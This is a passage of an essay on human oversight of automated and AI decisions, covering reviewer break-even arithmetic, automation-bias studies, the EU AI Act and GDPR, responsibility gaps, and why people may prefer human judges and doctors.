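One of Lawrence's remedies for System Zero was to make machines explain their decisions in terms that people understand. He thought this would require machines to have some sort of self-awareness. Language models now routinely produce such explanations, although nobody has established that they are self-aware.

Training an AI on human language makes it easier for people to question and correct it. AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself and gives no reasons for its moves, so a player who finds one strange has to work out its purpose from the board. A player can ask a language model what a move was for, object to the answer, and give a new instruction in ordinary English. The explanation may be wrong, but it often gives the player something to check. Even in Young's cases, where the models had followed misleading hints, they mentioned the hint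 in their reasoning 88% of the time.

Training for results can reduce this advantage. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of readable reasoning. Young notes that its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to follow. The model had learned from human text at an earlier stage, so it could write clearly, but the reward did not encourage it to.

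A system can therefore work differently from people and still be fairly easy to supervise, as long as it does much of its work in words that people can read. How readable it stays depends partly on what developers train for. Unfortunately, fluent writing also encourages the projection that Dreyfuss and Raux found. Supervisors need the model to write like a person, but they also have to remember that it may fail in ways a person wouldn't.

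### Whether a human reviewer improves results

Organisations often respond to these problems by putting a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve a machine's decision, or can change or stop it, before it takes effect. Whether this improves the decisions depends on two rates. Suppose the machine is right in a share A of cases, the reviewer corrects a share c of its mistakes, and the reviewer spoils a share s of its correct answers. The share of correct decisions is then

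A + c(1 − A) − sA

The reviewer helps only if c(1 − A) is greater than sA. As the machine gets better, it leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. Here is how many mistakes a reviewer must catch to break even, if they wrongly change just 1% of the correct answers:

| Machine's accuracy | Share of its mistakes the reviewer must correct |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 9% |
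| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 99% |

This treats all errors as equally bad. If missing a cancer is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, a reviewer can be worth having even when they reduce overall accuracy.

Reviewers often catch fewer mistakes than they could because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%, even though all the radiologists could examine the images themselves.

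Training doesn't seem to remove people's bias towards trusting AI advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors diagnostic cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its output. Those who received some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for those who received only correct advice. The trial was small, and the doctors could choose whether to consult the advice.

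People also make the opposite mistake. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work in which people abandoned a simple algorithm after seeing it make even minor errors that they would have forgiven in a human adviser. This raises s, the share of correct answers that the reviewer spoils.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, than on making decisions. The experiments all predate today's systems, but the break-even calculation suggests that more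 accurate AI would make the reviewer's job harder.

Some medical trials fit this pattern. Ethan Goh and colleagues reported in 2024 that 50 doctors scored 76% on written diagnostic cases when they could use GPT-4 and 74% when they couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. It may not have done better in a clinic, because somebody had already examined the patients and written up the findings, and the researchers had written the model's instructions carefully. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study in which high-quality AI predictions didn't make radiologists' diagnoses more accurate, because the radiologists gave the predictions the wrong weight.

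MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening in more than 100,000 women, had a much better result. In the AI group, software sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read the riskiest. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, and radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading. Follow-up results in 2026 showed no increase in cancers that turned up between screenings. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. It does show that people and AI can work well together when the software directs scarce human attention to the cases that need it.

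Results have been less encouraging for public decisions. In 2025, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported on a trial in a Wisconsin county that randomized whether a judge saw a computer's risk assessment before deciding on bail. Following the computer alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's. Seeing the assessments didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions, even though Vaccaro and her colleagues usually found a gain from combining human and machine when the human was the better of the two.

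### Rules that require a reviewer

Many laws require human oversight anyway. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He found that they depend on abilities that the evidence shows people mostly lack, such as telling which of an algorithm's recommendations are wrong. He argues that the policies also do harm, because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off its decisions, and can then blame that official when something goes wrong. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that the planned oversight works.

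His criticism is strongest where the reviewer exists mainly to make the algorithm acceptable. It is weaker where people want a human decision for reasons that don't depend on the reviewer's accuracy, such as being able to argue with the person who makes it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known current rule. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, and requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the risk and the circumstances, the overseers must be able to

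- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies someone at a distance, for example by their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

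None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a law that came into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

The list is sensible, and it includes automation bias, which many older rules ignored. But knowing about the bias offers weak protection if doctors with 20 hours of training still follow bad advice. "Effectively" could become a demanding standard if regulators ask for measurements of which errors overseers catch. If regulators accept a job description and a stop button as sufficient, Green's objection will apply to this law as well.

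### When a reviewer adds something

Reviewers are most useful when they have information that the machine doesn't. A loan officer who sees only the form the software used and its recommendation has little basis for disagreeing, but one who also phones the applicant's employer may learn that the job ended last week. Separate information lets the reviewer correct more mistakes without overturning more right answers, which is what the break-even calculation requires. It also helps if reviewers write down their own view before they see the machine's recommendation, because it can affect how they look at the evidence, as it apparently did with the mammograms.

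Using that information takes time. An official with 200 cases to approve in a day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which may be enough to read the recommendation but not to question it. An organisation that can't review every case properly would often do better to choose some for careful review, as the Swedish trial did, and to add a random sample in case the software is wrong about which ones are risky.

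Reviewers must be able to use their formal authority in practice. If overriding the AI requires a two-page justification while approving its decision takes one click, most reviewers will learn to approve. The same happens if a manager asks about every override that turned out badly but never about an approval that did. Reviewers overseeing fast-moving agents must also be able to stop them at once, without first proving that something is wrong.

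Reviewers can't learn how an unfamiliar system fails unless they find out how its decisions turned out. Participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment saw the result of all 60 practice choices, and many still misjudged the AI, so feedback probably needs to show separately how the AI does on each type of case. In some jobs, reviewers can see the outcomes of only some decisions. For example, a judge who keeps somebody in jail doesn't find out whether that person would have come back for trial. What reviewers learn can also go out of date when the developer replaces the model.

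Reviewers also need to keep practising the task themselves. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after four Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors found precancerous growths in 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28% before. The study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. If AI was the cause, a few months of working with it had made these doctors less able to notice growths it missed.

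## Why people may want a human to decide even when the machine is as good

So far, the case for a human reviewer has depended on whether the reviewer improves the results. Lawrence's fifth step doesn't depend on that. He claims that in many domains people care that a human is in charge, and they might care even if the human made exactly as many mistakes as the machine. If we assume for now that the two are equally accurate, anyone who still wants a human needs a reason other than better results.

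A machine can only be as accurate as a human on questions that have a right answer. If an algorithm predicts that a defendant will return for trial, the court can find out whether it was right, but nobody can check in the same way whether a burglar deserved two years in prison. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, would leave questions with a moral element to people. He considers machines only for decisions that officials make in large numbers and have plenty of data about, such as welfare claims and bail.

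### Standing behind a decision

In *Skin in the game*, a podcast interview from the investment firm Hg, Lawrence accepts that a machine's decision may often be better than a person's, but objects that the machine can't take responsibility for it. People have short lives and reputations to lose, so they have something at stake when they commit to a decision, and others can hold them to it. Lawrence noticed that his coding assistant had listed "AI Assistants" as the author of a software plan. He wouldn't allow this, even though the assistant was writing most of the code, because he would have to answer for any mistakes.

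Someone harmed by a wrong decision may want somebody to answer for it, so people may prefer a human who can face consequences. Facing consequences also makes people careful, but that can't be a reason to prefer a human here, since we have assumed that the machine makes no more mistakes than a human.

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. On his account, people are responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. With ordinary products, the instructions settle who had control. If people burn down their house while using a candle in the normal way, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. But suppose an office lift learns from the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour,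 so that he misses a meeting. Nobody in the building told it to do that, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted what it would learn.

This gap exists because the machine is unpredictable. A calculator is not human either, but it leaves no such gap because people can predict what it will do. A different kind of intelligence therefore matters here only if it makes the machine's failures harder to foresee.

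Institutions can pay for harm even when no individual was at fault. Matthias mentions taxes and insurance as ways to spread the cost of such accidents. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The law still has gaps, though. AIhub reports that the EU has withdrawn a planned directive on AI liability, although its new rules on defective products, which cover software, will apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

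Lawrence sees a weakness in relying on companies, because a business can let its owners escape their social obligations. They can cheat their customers, close the firm and keep their own reputations. Liability works only if the institution has something to lose and still exists when somebody complains.

But human decisions don't guarantee accountability either. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) discusses a ferry disaster after which the official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts couldn't identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault. American judges can't be sued for damages over their rulings, even very bad ones. So the people who make some of the most serious decisions are less exposed to the consequences than Lawrence's argument suggests.

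People harmed by a machine's decision can be compensated even if no human made it. They may also want an explanation and an admission that what happened was wrong. A manager can provide these if they chose the software, know its record and have the power to put the case right. This is a good reason to put a named person in charge of every such system, but not to have a person decide every case.

### A judge who could be judged

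*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that people who judge others in a democracy should be open to judgment themselves, a reason that applies to each decision. A juror can look at the defendant and think that, with worse luck, their places might have been reversed. The paper suggests that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) says the argument would still apply if machines produced better results in every respect.

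Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument depends on the judge's position in society, not on how the judge thinks. On their argument, a perfect emulation of a human brain that can't be arrested, fined or imprisoned shouldn't judge people, even though it would reason exactly as a human judge would. A creature with a completely unfamiliar mind may judge them if it lives as a citizen under the same laws as everyone else. Lawrence's claim about different kinds of intelligence therefore doesn't support the argument, and a machine that thought more like a person wouldn't weaken it.

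The argument also applies to some human judges. A citizen who rules on deportations will never face deportation, but few people conclude that only foreigners should hear these cases. A defender could say that role-reversal is an ideal courts should approach where they can. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that the ideal serves further ends, which AI judges might meet in other ways. For example, if the purpose is to stop officials from imposing burdens they will never bear, it may be enough for the people who write the software's rules to be subject to those rules.

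Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that role-reversal makes mercy easier, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. A judge who imagines being in the dock may go easier on a defendant. But a program trained on merciful sentences could hand down similar ones, leaving open whether that was mercy or only looked like it. This is the old dispute over whether the right outputs show understanding, and role-reversal doesn't settle it. Huq objects on more practical grounds that mercy is at the judge's discretion, so nobody has a right to it, and that it is already scarce in human courts.

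### Article 22 and being heard

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects their legal position or has a similarly serious effect, as a refusal of credit might. The exceptions are wide. An organisation may automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law permits it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, put their side and contest the result, so the article often provides an appeal to a human after a machine has decided.

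People usually defend a right to a human decision on grounds of dignity, arguing that software treats a person as a row of data. Huq doubts that humans are always more respectful. Welfare claimants may have to describe their failures to a powerful stranger who judges them in a few minutes and may dislike them. An impersonal program could be less humiliating. He mentions users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. This is a fair counterexample to the claim that human treatment is always more dignified, but those users had chosen a chatbot, so their experience is weak evidence about claimants who would have no choice.

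Huq also considers the interest in being heard. An Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it. Huq grants that her case is troubling but says we have to consider everybody who would use a right to human review. Some applicants whom the machine had correctly refused would also appeal, and the official wouldn't always be able to tell them from people like Taylor. Those with more money or education would probably appeal more often. Huq also points out that after the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from the sentencing guidelines in 2005, the differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places.

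Huq argues persuasively that these reasons don't justify a human decision in every case, but his argument is less persuasive about Taylor. She had information that the system lacked, and a system can be very accurate on average while giving people like her no way to correct it. Huq suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, from a system that doesn't rely on flawed data and meets professional standards. That would make mistakes like the one in Taylor's case rarer, but the people still affected would need to tell somebody. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) comes closer to what Taylor needed. It proposes that individuals should be able to contest AI decisions under a procedure modelled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair treatment by the state.

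### Valuing something because a person made it

Lawrence's evidence that people care about humans being in charge was that they pay more for handmade goods than for factory-made ones, for a live concert than for a stream, and for a play than for a film. These prices have other explanations too. Handmade goods take longer to make, theatres have limited seating, and concertgoers enjoy the crowd.

Experiments can remove most of these explanations by changing only what people believe about an object's origin. Christoph Fuchs and colleagues reported in 2015 that people found products more attractive when they were described as handmade, partly because they thought of them as made with love. The effect was stronger when people were choosing a gift for someone close to them. In 2023, C. Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar reported six experiments with nearly 3,000 participants in total.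 People valued art less when it was labelled as AI-made, even when they said they couldn't distinguish it from human work.

This preference is reasonable. Parents put a child's drawing on the fridge because their child drew it, and they would feel cheated if it turned out to be a machine's imitation. The same goes for an apology or a wedding speech, which people value partly because somebody took the trouble. Few people value a tax assessment for that reason. Lawrence's examples therefore support his argument in some domains, but they give no reason to want a human to process welfare claims.

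### The same words under a different label

Comforting someone is more like apologising to them than like assessing their tax. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, published in 2025 by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, people described emotional situations from their own lives and received a sympathetic reply written by AI. Those who were told that a human had written the reply rated it as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it, than those who were told that AI had. When people suspected that the supposed human had used AI, they rated the reply lower. The label made the most difference to replies that expressed shared feeling or care, where it matters most whether the writer felt anything.

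A well-written reply can matter more to people than whether a human wrote it. In four experiments with 556 participants, also from 2025, Dariya Ovsyannikova, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues found that people rated AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line workers, even when they knew which replies came from AI. But the participants were judging replies to other people's troubles, and someone in trouble themselves may care more about who is replying.

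Results about courts are harder to interpret. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat mentions a "human-AI fairness gap", the tendency to see human judges as fairer. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia measured this gap in two experiments published in 2022. Participants read about legal proceedings that differed only in details such as whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the party got a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to interpret. On average, they rated the human judge as fairer. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that was easy to interpret, and in some comparisons participants saw the AI court as no less fair than the human one.

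Participants' preference for a human judge depended more on whether they believed the judge would get the answer right and consider the case thoroughly than on whether they thought the judge had listened or understood the party's perspective. Many participants didn't believe the machine was as accurate, so they weren't expressing a preference for a human over an equally accurate machine.

Medicine is similar. In a study published in 2019, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered about 200 students a free assessment of their stress levels. They told one group that a doctor would do it and the other that a computer would, and told both that the diagnoses had been correct 82% to 85% of the time. In the doctor group 40% signed up, compared with 26% in the computer group. From this and other experiments, the researchers concluded that people worry that a machine will treat them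 as an average patient and miss what is unusual about them. This is again a doubt about results, because a patient can accept the machine's overall record and still think it will be wrong about them.

In a 2024 paper, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde found that such doubts extend to doctors who use AI. Across two studies, 2,280 people read the same medical advice under different labels. They rated it as less reliable and less empathetic when it was attributed to an AI, or to a doctor working with one, than when it was attributed to a doctor alone.

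These experiments suggest that people want humans for at least two reasons. With comfort and art, the human origin is part of what they want. When they want a human judge or doctor, they seem largely to be treating being human as a sign of quality, so evidence about quality could in principle change their minds.

### Whether the preference will last

In a 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues found that people tended to favour AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment. If either condition was missing, they tended to favour a human. Showing people that a machine is more accurate should therefore make them more willing to accept it for jobs such as detecting fraud, but may do little for jobs such as counselling.

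People seem especially reluctant to let machines make moral decisions. In nine studies reported in 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked machines making such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the outcome was good. People were more accepting when the machine only gave advice or seemed more expert, but their dislike was hard to get rid of.

There is less evidence about familiarity. Huq predicts that what strikes us as dehumanising will seem ordinary to our children, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people may one day demand that AI make government decisions. This has happened with other machines. People once expected an attendant to operate the lift, and hardly anybody misses the attendant now. But the recent figures don't show a steady move towards acceptance. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American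 adults in June 2025, 50% said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In 2021, before most of them could have used a chatbot like today's, the figure was 37%. (The question was about AI in general, so people may have been thinking of jobs or fake videos rather than decisions.)

Knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily make people keener to use it, either. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found in a 2025 paper that people who understood AI less were more receptive to using it, apparently because it seemed more magical. A long study that followed the same people as machines began to decide their claims or loans would be much better evidence than any of these studies.

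### What 200 extra errors buy

So far we have assumed that the machine is only as good as the human. Suppose instead that an agency has 10,000 cases to decide, and that humans would get 5% of them wrong and the machine 3%. Humans would make 500 errors and the machine 300, so requiring humans to decide would mean 200 more errors.

Suppose that having a human decide raises the average chance of a wrong decision by 2 percentage points. If a mistake costs the claimant £1,000, the expected cost is £20 per claimant, and many people might pay that to deal with a person. But if a mistake means a year in prison for someone innocent, the expected extra time in prison is about a week (2% of 365 days). A defendant who would prefer a human judge might not accept that risk to have one.

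The agency could let people choose. If one in ten asked for a human, there would be only about 20 extra errors. This is fair when the people who choose are also the ones harmed by the errors, but often they aren't. A defendant who picks the more lenient and less accurate judge may go free and hurt someone else. Flint, Michigan, had a very effective machine-learning tool for predicting which homes had dangerous water pipes. According to Huq, the city gave up the tool in 2018 under pressure from the community, and crews found defective pipes far less often once people chose where to dig. Other families presumably went on using bad pipes while crews dug up sound ones.

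A critic could say that the preference for humans is a prejudice that harms other people. Shops once defended hiring only white staff by saying that their customers preferred it, and we don't accept that excuse. The comparison is imperfect, since rejecting a machine probably doesn't wrong it, but it shows that a preference doesn't justify a practice just because many people share it. Human decision makers are also biased, and they can be as hard to understand as any software. For example, a defendant who doesn't understand the court system may learn no more from a judge than from a risk score.

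Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, warn against assuming that machines would decide better just because humans decide badly. They argue that this reasoning leaves out the emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. They are right that human failings don't prove anything about machines. In the example, though, we already know the machine makes fewer mistakes, so a defender of human decisions has to say which of those considerations is worth 200 errors.

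One reason people may prefer human decisions is that a machine's errors can repeatedly fall on the same people. Suppose that 10,000 good candidates each apply to the same ten employers. If human recruiters wrongly reject 5% of them, and the recruiters' mistakes are independent, practically nobody gets rejected by all ten. If all the employers use the same software and it wrongly rejects 3%, there are fewer mistakes in total, but the same 300 people get rejected everywhere. The difference may be smaller in practice, because real recruiters share prejudices, so their mistakes aren't independent, and employers could use different software. Still, a lower error rate isn't enough to show that a system treats people better.

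The other reasons for having a human decide are weaker when doing so adds 200 errors. Accountability doesn't justify the extra errors in most cases, because a named manager and a solvent institution can answer for a machine's decisions. Being heard doesn't require a human to make the original decision if there is a proper appeal. Human origin can justify the errors when it is part of what people want, but in most official decisions it isn't. The role-reversal argument can still hold, since its defenders never claimed that role-reversal improved results. It is most plausible for criminal punishment, where a community condemns one of its own members, but even there it would mean imprisoning more innocent people for the sake of democratic equality.

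Having humans decide may also disadvantage some people more than others. Levesque (2024) calls it "analog privilege" when most people get automated treatment while the well-off or well-connected get a human, as in legal services and the moderation of online content. This is a familiar kind of unfairness if the human is better. If the machine is better, wealthy people who insist on a human get a worse decision, although it may be a more sympathetic one.

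### Deciding and signing

All these reasons assume that the human really decides. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to have software draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals, using the hearing transcript and the evidence. A human referee would review and sign each ruling. The aim was to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. If a referee revised a draft, the department would investigate the discrepancy, so it would be easier to accept the draft than to change it.

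A signature of this kind offers little of what people want from a human decision. By Matthias's standard, the referee would hardly be responsible, because five minutes isn't enough to learn the facts of a disputed case and form a separate view. The referee might still get the blame, as Green warned. The claimant would have had a hearing, but the person who signed might have read almost none of what the claimant said. Role-reversal can hardly matter either if the referee, who could also lose a job, never pictures the claimant's situation.

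Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* criticises the lack of guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review under the GDPR's Article 22. European regulators did say in 2018 that a token gesture isn't enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, ruling that calculating a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the article just by having an employee pass on the result.

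Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed on all counts, from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity. He would rather involve people before, after and above the loop, with legal ways to shape and contest automated decisions. For example, people could set a system's aims, hear appeals against its decisions, and have the power to shut it down.

In the example with 10,000 cases, spending five minutes signing each decision would take about 833 hours. If the agency let the machine decide and used those hours for appeals, about 277 people could each have three hours with someone who would listen and had the power to change the result.
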